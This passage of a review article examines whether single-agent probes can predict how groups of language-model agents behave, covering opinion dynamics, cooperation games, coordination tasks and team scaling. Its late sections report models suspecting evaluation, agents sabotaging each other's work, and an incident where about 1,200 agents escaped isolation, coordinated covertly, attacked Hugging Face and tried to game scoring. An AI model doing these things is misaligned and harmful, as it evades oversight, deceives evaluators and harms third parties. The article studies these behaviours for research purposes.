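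Across five models, the gain ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the neighbour's opinion moved from 20 to 80, Claude's answer would shift by 9 points and DeepSeek's by 26. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the gain. But a number attributed to no one had almost the same effect as a neighbour's opinion, so the gain measures a response to information in general, not specifically to other agents.

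### Real influence or the model's own answer

Agents can also agree without influencing one another. If every copy already believes that the Earth is round, a group will reach that answer whatever its members say. Yang's diagnostic detects this by starting groups at different average opinions and checking whether the final average depends on the starting one.

Suppose an agent's next opinion is a weighted average of its contacts' opinions (weight γ), the model's own preferred answer *p* (weight η) and the agent's initial opinion (the remaining weight). If everyone has equal overall influence and the group starts at an average of *m*₀, its final average is

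$$m^*=(1-\kappa)m_0+\kappa p,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.4, η = 0.3 and *p* = 10, κ is 0.5. A group whose average starts at 20 ends at 15, and one whose average starts at 80 ends at 45. The 60-point difference shrinks to 30, so the slope of the final average against the starting average is 0.5. A slope near 1 means the group averages its members' opinions, while a slope near 0 means it moves to the model's own answer.

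Yang also measured the bias, the average change from start to finish. On four debatable topics, such as remote work and nuclear power, groups of four models ended within about 1.5 points of their starting average. On the claim that the Earth is flat, the average fell by about 46 points in groups of Claude and GPT-5.5 but hardly moved in Gemini groups. In 2023, Chuang and colleagues had reported that agents reach consensus through a bias towards accuracy. Yang concludes that they had combined two separate effects. Yang ran newer models, so the evidence doesn't show how much each effect contributed to the original result.

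The flat-Earth claim has a weakness as a test, because the model's answer lies at the end of the scale, where opinions can't fall any further. Yang therefore used facts with answers in the middle, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water, which is about 71. Some groups started at 15 and others at 90. The slopes were:

| Model | Water on the Earth's surface (71%) | Water in the body (60%) | Oxygen in the air (21%) |
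|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Qwen groups reached the answer that the model gives alone, wherever they started, so that answer is a good forecast for them. On the first fact, DeepSeek and Gemini groups kept their starting average, even when it was far from 71. To forecast the result for these two models, a developer would need to know what the agents believed at the start.

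### Influence from several neighbours

An agent's coupling gain with one neighbour doesn't show how it will respond to a group. With five neighbours stating numbers instead of one, Claude's gain rose from 0.15 to 0.42 and GPT-5.5's from 0.18 to 0.67. When a single neighbour gave a written argument instead of a number, GPT-5.5's gain rose from 0.18 to 0.35, but DeepSeek's fell from 0.43 to 0.27.

Yang then measured the group pull, which is how far an agent's stance moves when it reads written arguments from several neighbours who hold a different position. Six live agents later discussed a topic in the same format:

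| Model | Gain from one neighbour's number | Pull from a group's arguments | Final spread of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | About 0.01 | 59 to 76 for these three models |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | At most 0.01 | |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | At most 0.01 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |

The two models with the lowest gain from one neighbour were the ones whose groups agreed, so this measure ranks the models backwards. The group pull correctly separates the models whose groups agreed from the others, and measuring it requires only one agent and a set of prepared arguments. An offline probe can therefore predict something about a live discussion if its prompt resembles what the agents will read.

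Yang argues that the neighbours' influences don't simply add up. If they did, a model that responds to one neighbour would also respond to several who agree. The first two columns aren't quite comparable, since one uses numbers and the other uses arguments. But DeepSeek's gain was 0.27 with one written argument and its pull was about 0.01 with several, so the format alone can't explain the drop. Across 15 models, the gain from one neighbour and the group pull had a correlation of −0.48, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). The safer conclusion is that the gain from one neighbour is a poor substitute for the group pull, not that a high gain predicts a low pull.

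Across 16 models, those with a stronger group pull tended to have a smaller final spread (correlation −0.70). Group pull accounted for about half of the variation in final spread between models. Mixtral 8x22B was a clear exception. It had a strong group pull, but its agents still disagreed at the end. In a network where each agent heard from only two others, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups still ended closer together than the other three, but their final spread rose from less than 5 points to about 35.

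## Behaviour in games as a predictor of team performance

Most of the forecasts so far start from one model's responses and calculate what a group of its copies will do. Yang instead compared 16 models to see whether those with a stronger group pull ended up closer to agreement. Predicting from such a correlation doesn't require knowing why it holds, but it does require data from many models, and the prediction may fail for models unlike them.

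A calculation can predict a group's behaviour from a single model because it traces how the agents affect one another. A correlation across models doesn't require this step, so researchers can use it for work that is too complicated to describe with a response function, such as writing a scientific report. However, each model counts as only one data point, no matter how many times researchers run it.

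### Six games as an entrance test

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, ran the largest test of this kind. They took 41 models whose files anyone can download, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and had each one play six games from behavioural economics:

| Game | What a player chooses | What the player earns | Best choice for the whole group |
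|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Effort from 0 to 10 | Twice the lowest effort of any player, minus its own effort | 10 |
| Common pool | How many tokens to take from a pool of 100, up to 10 | The tokens taken, plus an equal share of three times what is left | 0 |
| Common pool with sanctions | The same, followed by optional fines for members of its own group | The same, minus 1 for each fine imposed and 2 for each fine received | 0 |
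| Collective risk | How many of 10 tokens to give in each of ten rounds | The tokens kept, with a 50% chance of losing them all if gifts total less than 100 | Just enough to reach 100 |
| O-Ring | How many units to draw from a pool of 200, up to 10 | 20 if both teams produce enough, minus the units drawn | 6 |
| Public goods | How to divide 10 tokens between itself, its group and everyone | The tokens kept, plus shares of the two pools, which grow by 100% and 50% | All to its group |

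Each game had ten players in two groups of five, all running the same model, and the prompt listed the results of earlier rounds. The games are therefore small group trials rather than offline probes. A single copy could supply the first-round choices, but later choices depend on what the other nine players did.

Kumar and colleagues ran every game 50 times per model and averaged the model's choices, such as its effort in the weakest-link game. They call a model's six averages its cooperative profile. A model's estimated profile changed little after about 20 runs per game.

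A stable average may still measure something other than cooperation. Several small models chose high numbers in every game. They took 9.5 to 10 tokens from the common pool, which is selfish, but put in 9.9 to 10 units of effort in the weakest-link game, which is cooperative. In the collective-risk game, they gave 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round, when about one is enough. These models probably didn't understand how the games differ. Two of the published prompts may have added to the confusion, since the sanctions prompt divides the common pool among eight players when ten were playing, and the public-goods prompt describes a group of five as having eight members.

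### From games to scientific reports

The same models then worked in teams on four science tasks with artificial data: changes in animal populations, faults in industrial sensors, medical markers and the mapping of natural resources. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence to prepare the data, build a model, evaluate it and write a report, and could send work back to an earlier team. The teams shared a token budget of between $0.50 and $10.

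Kumar and colleagues sampled 3,473 combinations of model and condition and ran nearly all of them five times. GPT-5.4 mini, which was not among the 41 models, graded each report on accuracy (whether it found the patterns planted in the data), quality (how rigorous the analysis was) and completeness (how many of seven standard sections had real content). A second model's grades correlated well with the first's on quality (0.88) and completeness (0.83), but less well on accuracy (0.59).

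The researchers fitted a formula that predicts each grade from the six game scores. It also includes the model's size, whether it reasons before answering, and its results on benchmarks of instruction-following, general knowledge and mathematics. The next table shows how much each grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes when a game score rises by one standard deviation and everything else in the formula stays the same:

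| Game score | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Common pool: tokens taken | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (interval includes zero) |
| Common pool with sanctions: tokens taken | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Collective risk: tokens given | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-Ring: units drawn | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Public goods: tokens given to own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

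Models that put more effort into the weakest-link game wrote more accurate but less complete reports, and models that gave more to their group in the public-goods game wrote reports that were less accurate and less complete. If the games measured a general willingness to cooperate, cooperative choices should have gone with better reports in both games and on both measures.

Only the O-Ring score has a clear effect in the same direction on all three grades. In this game, players draw units to raise their team's output, and their contributions multiply, so one player who draws nothing reduces the output to zero. If all ten players draw five units, each team produces 23, short of the required 50. If they draw six, each team produces 54. The models that drew more units wrote worse reports. This contradicts Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that models that invest in team production write better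 reports, because drawing units is how a player invests. Drawing more helps the group up to six units and wastes resources beyond that, and a single coefficient can't separate these two effects.

The two largest coefficients in the table come from nearly identical games. A model that takes one standard deviation more in both common-pool games gains 0.651 in quality from one and loses 0.520 from the other, a net gain of 0.131. Kumar and colleagues interpret the contrast as reflecting how models respond to the threat of punishment. However, regressions also often produce large opposite coefficients when two predictors are correlated. In the original fit, the science results could influence the estimated game scores. When the researchers estimated the game scores separately, the two coefficients shrank to +0.418 and −0.261, but no coefficient in the table changed sign.

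The science tasks are also unlikely to have posed the dilemma that the games were meant to capture, because the shared budget was probably never scarce for most teams. At the prices charged, a model with the median token counts spent about 15 cents per run, and only two of the 41 models averaged more than the smallest budget of 50 cents. The size of the budget had no clear effect on any grade.

When Kumar and colleagues told agents to think about what the other players know and want, the agents' choices in the games moved closer to what was best for the group. The same kind of instruction made their science reports slightly more complete, but no more accurate and no better in quality. The game scores may therefore predict performance because they reflect some trait of the model other than cooperativeness, as the researchers warn.

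### What 41 models can show

The formula has eleven predictors that describe the model: six game scores and five controls. Eleven columns of random numbers would explain, on average, 11/40, or about 28%, of the variation in the average grades of 41 models. The models are also not fully independent, since ten are versions of Qwen3 and four of its sizes appear both with and without reasoning.

The 3,473 conditions don't solve this problem, because a model's game scores are the same in all of them. The formula treats the conditions as independent evidence, with no term for a model that does consistently better or worse than predicted. If the errors for two conditions of the same model had a correlation of 0.1, then with an average of 85 conditions per model, the standard errors should be about three times as large (√(1 + 84 × 0.1) ≈ 3.1). The effect of O-Ring on accuracy would still be distinguishable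 from zero, but that of the weakest-link game would not. The number of conditions also varied from 6 to 179 per model, and some of the most capable models had few, so the fit mostly describes models that were cheap to run.

A better test would leave out one model, fit the formula to the other 40, and forecast the missing model's team performance. Repeating this for every model would show how well behaviour in the games predicts the performance of a new one. Leaving out whole families would be stricter, since versions of Qwen3 resemble each other. The forecasts should also be more accurate than those from a formula that uses only model size and benchmark scores. Kumar and colleagues report no such test, so they have found an association among the models they studied but have not yet tested it as a way to choose new ones.

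One round of all six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, and one run of the science task took 10.4 minutes, so 20 rounds of the games take about as long as three science runs. A developer interested in one particular task could spend that half hour running her actual team on it. The games would save time if the same profile predicted performance on many tasks.

### Strategies that developers can read in advance

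Agents are easier to predict if they commit to a strategy before they meet. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in ordinary language. The prompt asked for a selfish or a collective attitude, using four synonyms for each. Each model then turned its description into a program that chose whether to cooperate in each round. The researchers collected 9,216 programs for simplified versions of the public-goods, collective-risk and common-pool games.

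Once the strategy is a program, a developer doesn't have to estimate the response function from samples. She can run the program on any history and see what it does, and the deployed agent will follow the same rule. If the program makes random choices, she can run it many times with little compute. She can also read it and reject a dangerous strategy before use. She should read the program as well as the description, because Willis and colleagues kept programs with faulty reasoning as long as they ran without errors.

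The programs saw only how many opponents had cooperated in each earlier round. With three opponents, this number is 0, 1, 2 or 3, so a game of seven rounds has 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4,096 = 5,461 possible histories before a decision. Willis and colleagues tested each program on all of them and called the results its behavioural fingerprint. With 64 players and 20 rounds, the last decision alone has about 2 × 10³⁴ possible histories, which is too many to list, but software can still play out a sample of games without querying a language model.

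Averaging a fingerprint can hide what matters for the group. When the programs played the public-goods game against each other, Gemini was the most robust of the three models, and even groups made up entirely of its selfish strategies did fairly well. Yet its collective strategies cooperated in only 39% of the histories, compared with 68% for Claude and 67% for GPT, and its selfish strategies cooperated in 14%. The average is misleading here because it gives equal weight to every history, and three quarters of the histories lead up to the final round, when Gemini's selfish strategies defected. In earlier rounds, they cooperated much more than the other models' selfish strategies.

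The same programs could do well in a small group and badly in a large one. In the common-pool game, groups of four Gemini strategies did well with any mix of attitudes. In groups of 64, even a group with only collective strategies got a total payoff just halfway between the worst and best possible. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well at every size up to 256. The four-player fingerprints alone could not have shown this, because a rule such as "cooperate if two others did" depends on most of the other players in a group of four but only a small fraction of them in a group of 64.

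Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of someone who had earned more. The table shows where this process led after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is the total payoff as a share of the possible range:

| Game | Welfare in groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 | Collective attitude in groups of 4 | Collective attitude in groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
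| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Part of the difference comes from the games. In the public-goods game, a player who contributes one token gets back 0.50 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so contributors lose more in the larger group. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperative strategies, which other users then copy because of their high earnings. The results varied with how strongly users responded to differences in earnings, but larger groups were more likely to do poorly in every case.

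These forecasts apply to agents that follow their programs. An assistant that calls the language model in every round may not follow the strategy it would have written beforehand. If it doesn't, the developer needs a response function again.

### Good alone, worse in pairs

Perhaps a developer could skip the games and choose the model that is best at the task. CoordinationQA (2023), an early test of the skills behind coordination, uses multiple-choice questions about situations in cooperative games. The questions test whether a model understands the situation, what its partner knows and what the two should do next. Because each question needs a correct answer, the test misses failures that occur when partners choose different but equally good answers.

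In an example from *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Grok 3 had to find a path through a maze, and each saw a map with about half the squares hidden. One gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. Either convention would have worked if both had used it. The start and goal lay on the diagonal, so their coordinates were the same in both conventions and the agents didn't notice the mismatch.

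Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes under three conditions. In the first, a single agent received the full map. In the second, a single agent received two half-hidden maps. In the third, two copies of the model received one half-hidden map each and had to agree on every move. The second condition shows how much of the difficulty comes from combining information. About a third of the models did significantly worse there than with the full map, but nearly all did worse in pairs than alone. Small models trained to imitate larger ones had especially large drops. Part of the gap could come from the format, since pairs had to proceed one move at a time, while a single agent could plan the whole route and review it once.

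A pair's score also depended on who spoke first. The table gives the average share of the distance to the goal that each pair covered:

| Model that starts | Partner: o3 | Partner: GPT-4.1 | Partner: GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Averaging the scores that o3 and GPT-4.1 mini each get with a copy of themselves gives a forecast of 0.64 for the pair. This is close to the result when GPT-4.1 mini starts, but 0.13 too low when o3 does. Other pairs scored outside the range set by the two models' scores with their own copies. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.48 with a copy of itself and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.76, but together they scored 0.86 when Gemini started.

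The opening message explains much of the order effect. In Davidson and colleagues' example, o3 began by defining its coordinates, listing every square it could see and asking about the hidden ones. GPT-4.1 mini asked what its partner saw near the start but didn't propose a way to name positions. When o3 wrote only the first message and two copies of GPT-4.1 mini wrote the rest, their score rose substantially. o3 helped less when it joined later, because it tended to adopt the vague style that the weaker agents had established.

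A model's opening message could be a useful offline probe. It doesn't depend on anything a partner has said, so a researcher can get it from a single copy and check whether it defines the coordinates, the start and the goal. Davidson and colleagues found that pairs whose conversations established such common ground did better, even after accounting for model family and path length. They scored whole conversations, so we don't yet know how well the opening alone would predict the result.

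Skill at one form of teamwork may not carry over to another. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* found that groups of o3 agents achieved 17% of the best possible result, while groups of the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%, although both had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. To find the cause, the researchers replaced one side of the agents' communication with software, and found that several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. In the mazes, o3 had been one of the best partners, so a developer who ranked models by their maze scores would have chosen badly for this task.

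### When a team beats one agent

Many developers want to know whether to use a team at all. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on code did worse than one alone. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule that would predict such results from how well one agent does the task.

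They compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and software joined their answers together. In the others, a lead agent directed the work, the agents debated as equals, or they combined both methods. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and teams and single agents had the same computing budget. The preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gives the average success rates:

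| Task | One agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Web research | 0.318 | 0.347 |
| Command-line work | 0.344 | 0.350 |
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | 0.631 |
| Fixing software | 0.522 | 0.511 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 0.568 | 0.346 |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | 0.664 |

Kim and colleagues concluded that adding agents is unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The averages fit this rule for all six tasks except office work, although the gain in command-line work is negligible. The type of work also matters. Several agents can study a company's filings, news and operations at the same time, whereas crafting an object takes a few steps in a fixed order, and dividing those steps among agents only adds messages.

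The 45% figure comes from a regression. With all variables in standard units, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040-0.236\,P,$$

where *P* is the single agent's success rate. It reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. The 95% interval for the value 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the other coefficient is exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average success rate to 0.66 above it.

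A threshold can also appear without any change in how well agents coordinate. Suppose that, at every skill level, a team solves 20% of the tasks that one agent would fail and fails 20% of those the agent would solve. If one agent solves 30% of the tasks, the team gains 14 percentage points and loses 6. At 70%, these figures are reversed. The benefit disappears at 50% because fewer failures are left to correct. *PACE* (2026) raises this problem of bounded scores and adds that, in existing studies, high and low success rates come from different benchmarks, which makes the effect of skill hard to separate from that of the task.

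Chance biases the results in the same direction. The tests of software fixes and command-line work used 20 tasks per configuration, so a success rate near 45% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. If a single agent gets lucky, it will appear to be above the threshold, and its team will appear to have lowered performance.

Kim and colleagues report that the rule correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of the new configurations they tested on software fixes and command-line work. On software fixes, all four kinds of team did worse than one agent on average, so always predicting that teams don't help would also have done well. They call the threshold a "practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle."

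Their full formula picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations left out of the fitting, compared with 20% for a random choice. The data used for fitting usually included the same model on the same task in another arrangement, because the researchers left out individual configurations rather than whole models or tasks. The 87% therefore doesn't show how well the formula would do with a new model on a new task. The formula was also much worse at predicting the success rate itself, explaining 37.3% of the variation. A much simpler formula, with only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36.0%. The other measurements, such as the number of messages, added almost nothing, and most of them require running the team.

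*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the rule that a team should help when a single agent scores below 45%, using agents that help customers under a written policy. The single agent was the better choice at every level of ability, including below 45%. Only two cases were clearly below that threshold, and the team may have been at a disadvantage because its planner could not see the tool descriptions. Still, a low score for one agent is not enough reason to expect a team to do better.

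## From controlled tests to deployed agents

In most controlled tests, an agent reads a short prompt with a fixed layout, so the researcher knows everything that can vary. Deployed agents often keep notes, use tools and write to one another in their own words. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Sap and colleagues studied agents that had persistent memory, email accounts, a chat service, files and a command line. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks, some helpfully and some as attackers. By the end, an agent's next action could depend on a message or file from any earlier day, and an offline probe would have to reproduce that message or file.

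### How history multiplies the prompts

In the two-word naming game, a memory of up to five encounters has 1,365 possible states, because each encounter has four possible records. For a memory of up to *H* encounters, the number of states is

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H}4^h=\frac{4^{H+1}-1}{3}$$

which comes to 1,398,101 for ten encounters. More words make the table grow faster, and so does text. The last column below assumes that the partner also gives a reason, and that only ten different reasons exist:

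| Encounters remembered | Two words | Ten words | Two words and one of ten reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 10,101 | 1,641 |
| 5 | 1,365 | About 10 billion | About 105 million |
| 10 | 1,398,101 | About 10²⁰ | About 10¹⁶ |

Filling the two-word table for ten encounters would take about four hours at a hundred token-score readings per second. Counting 200 sampled answers for each entry instead would take about a month at the same rate. A complete table is impossible for agents that write freely, because two histories will rarely contain exactly the same text.

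A group reaches only a few of these memories. If 24 agents have 1,200 pairwise encounters, they make 2,400 decisions, so at most 2,400 different memories can affect the run. A simulation could query the model only when it reaches a new memory, and store the answer for reuse. But if nearly every memory is new, this takes about as many queries as running the group. The alternative is to summarise the history, for example by counting dismissals, and to check against trial runs that the summary keeps the information the agents respond to.

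### Behaviour that appears only over many rounds

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) uses a game in which each player submits a number without seeing the others' numbers. The numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, all players learn whether the sum was too high or too low, and in half of the games they also learn by how much. A game ends after 15 rounds if the group hasn't reached the target.

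Suppose the target is 60 and three players each submit 10. The sum is too low by 30. If each player adds 30, the sum becomes 120, which is too high by 60. If each then subtracts 60, it is too low by 120. When *N* players all correct the whole error, the error changes sign and grows by a factor of *N* − 1. The group would have succeeded at once if one player had added 30 and the others had stayed at 10.

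Maini and colleagues ran 18 groups of 2 to 17 agents and compared them with human groups of the same sizes. Each group played ten games in a row, and its agents could see their earlier guesses and the feedback. The table gives the average number of rounds needed to solve a game when players were told the size of the error. Unsolved games count as 15 rounds. The agents in the three single-model rows reasoned before guessing.

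| | 2–3 players | 4–7 players | 10–17 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 8.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.0 | 13.7 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.3 | 14.6 | 14.8 |
| Groups of different models | 13.8 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

On average, human groups corrected about 77% of the error in the next round, while the models corrected about 139%. If every round followed these averages, each round would shrink the error to 23% of its previous size in human groups and to 39% in model groups, so both would soon be close to the target. Model groups took much longer, so the average correction can't fully explain the difference. Most agents kept changing their numbers even near the end of a game, which makes it hard to hit a target exactly. In large human groups, 19% of players kept one number for an entire game with numerical feedback, while no players did so in any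 model condition.

People also learned from one game to the next. With numerical feedback, human groups needed about 0.6 fewer rounds in each successive game. Most models hardly improved, and Gemini with reasoning needed about 0.9 more rounds each time.

A first-round probe would show only the opening guess, because switching requires an earlier guess, overcorrection requires feedback, and learning across games requires several games. A probe with a short invented history could still measure switching and overcorrection. A training experiment by Maini and colleagues provides some support for this. They rewarded a Qwen2.5 model for keeping its previous guess, first on invented histories and then on simulated ones, and tested it in new group games. The probability of keeping a guess rose from near 0 to near 1 during training. Groups often did best with a version whose probability was in between,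 since a group can't correct its error if no model changes its guess.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used the same game with ten copies of GPT-4.1. The agents learned only whether the sum was too high or too low, and they didn't know the size of their group. One prompt gave only the rules. A second gave each agent its own persona, with an occupation and personality. A third added an instruction to think about what the others might do. Riedl ran 200 groups with each prompt.

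The personas made agents more likely to develop lasting differences, such as guessing higher than the rest, and the added instruction strengthened this effect. Riedl also found that the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error only under the third prompt, so those groups behaved more orderly than the others. A first-round probe could show that two personas start with different numbers, but not whether the difference lasts or whether the agents' later changes complement each other.

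Success rates didn't differ significantly between the three prompts. Evidence that the third prompt raised success indirectly, by making the agents' behaviour more complementary, was borderline (*p* = 0.053). Correctly predicting that agents will take on stable roles therefore doesn't yet predict that they will do the task better. In further tests, some agents running Qwen3, a reasoning model, got stuck in endless reasoning as they tried to reconcile their strategy with the group's feedback. A response table that includes only valid guesses can't represent an agent that never answers.

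### Mixed groups and identity labels

Predicting how a mixed group will behave requires a separate response function for each model. Those functions may also depend on what the agents know about one another. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested this with groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from three to five families of open models, such as Gemma and Qwen. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes. In the other, they voted on whom to remove until only a few were left. In each round of both games, every agent sent its vote and a short message to two others of its choice. Neither game rewarded agents for supporting their own model family.

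Some groups saw no family names and some saw the true ones. In the mislabelled control, the researchers shuffled the names so that every agent received a false one, which separates the effect of the name from that of the model behind it. They then grouped agents by how often one agent's vote matched the vote another had just sent it, and compared these clusters with the families. A score near 0 means that the two are unrelated, and 1 means that they coincide. For groups of 12 with equally large families, the scores were:

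| Names that agents saw | Families used for comparison | Electing a leader | Removing agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| True | True | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Shuffled | Announced | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Shuffled | True | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Agents clustered by the name they saw, even when that name was false. Color names such as "teal" and "coral" also split the groups, so the reputation of a company or model can't be the only cause. In leader elections with 12 agents, true family names increased the number of rounds by 46% and the text generated by 82%, and reduced the success rate by 14%. When the elected leader's answer to a hard science question counted as the group's answer, groups of 12 with true names were right 11% less often.

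The researchers also found the effect by measuring one model at a time. They took the prompts that live agents had received and computed the probability that each agent's model assigned to its peers' votes. Without names, a model assigned nearly the same probability to votes from its own family as to votes from others. With names, it assigned higher probability to votes from agents with its own label, even when the names had been shuffled and the label was false. This method is close to an offline probe with logged histories, and the results suggest that a developer could detect the problem by adding and removing names in a single agent's prompt.

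However, she would need more prompts, because giving each of five remembered partners one of three family names raises the number of possible sequences from 32 to 7,776. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the names from the agents and keeping them only in the software that manages the group, which would also simplify the forecast. They tested only open models in text-only games, so the size of the effect in other groups is uncertain. The results also don't show whether the benefits of names that carry useful information, such as "tester", outweigh their drawbacks.

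### Free messages and tools

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests that come closer to deployment. In one, up to 80 copies of a Claude model spent 12 hours building a computer game. Each had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum and a code repository. In an early version of this test, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their first branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". This resembles a one-shot choice without communication, so asking one copy for a branch name many times should predict how often the agents match. At least 35% of the pairs of agents chose the same name, and a similar share of the pairs of answers from the single copy should match.

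Copies of the same model can become less alike as they work. In a search for software flaws, 45 agents started with identical prompts and shared a forum. They built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaws. A response function measured with the opening prompt would describe these agents less and less accurately, even though they all ran the same model.

In another test, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups of the other Claude models in 17% to 36%. Solo scores were too similar across models to predict this gap. A more useful test would give one copy of a model a decisive private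 fact and a record of three colleagues who favour the other option, and measure how often it mentions the fact.

Anthropic also had three copies of a model convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Agents locked each other out of the machine and wrote programs to stop each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent shutting out the rest or never settled. Forecasts for one version of a model may therefore be badly wrong for the next.

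### When a model suspects a test

A forecast also assumes that the model answers a probe as it would answer the same prompt in use. This may not hold if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one Anthropic model, expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a similar finding by OpenAI that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

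These findings come from general safety testing, so they don't show whether a model's suspicion that it is being watched changes its choice of word, its tendency to follow a majority or its response to a partner's message. No published test of this seems to exist. The nearest evidence is Bin Tareaf's finding that whether models recognised an experiment didn't predict how they behaved in it, but recognising a published game is different from suspecting that someone is watching.

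The possible error is easy to calculate. Suppose that a model dismisses an alert with probability *a* when it suspects a test and *b* when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in a share *s* of probes and a share *t* of deployed decisions, and nothing else differs, the probe is wrong by

$$(s-t)(a-b).$$

With *s* = 0.4, *t* = 0.1, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.7, the measured dismissal rate is 0.06 too low. This error could change the forecast near a tipping point. It disappears if suspicion doesn't affect the choice or is equally common in both settings. An exact copy of a deployment prompt gives a model no clue that it is in a probe. Invented histories are riskier because they may look artificial. Live trial runs can also arouse suspicion if their files or tools look fake.

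### The July 2026 incident

Agents have already coordinated on a large scale without anyone planning it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs a case at OpenAI from messages and transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July, OpenAI ran a test of hacking skills on tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through shared software and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked.

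Some agents assigned work to others, and the group developed its own signals for pausing or stopping a task. Some ran experiments that risked their own success to gain information for the rest. Many of the agents that discovered the channel had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and were already looking for a way to cheat. The participants were therefore not a random sample of all the copies. An average response across every agent in the test would describe them poorly, even if each measurement were accurate.

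In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a researcher at the Cooperative AI Foundation, shares Reid and colleagues' objection that tests of a single agent can't show how a group will develop. Anderson bases this on how the incident unfolded, not on a comparison of probe forecasts with live groups. The incident shows that such coordination is possible, but it doesn't show whether a well-designed probe would have given a warning.

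### What laboratories test

Developers publish the results of their safety and capability tests in system cards. Anderson reviewed these cards in August 2026 and found almost no tests of interacting agents. The exceptions were Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic lists "multi-agent orchestration" among the capabilities it tested in Opus 5. Orchestration usually means directing other agents towards a goal, so skill at it is weak evidence of how a large group of equal copies will treat one another.

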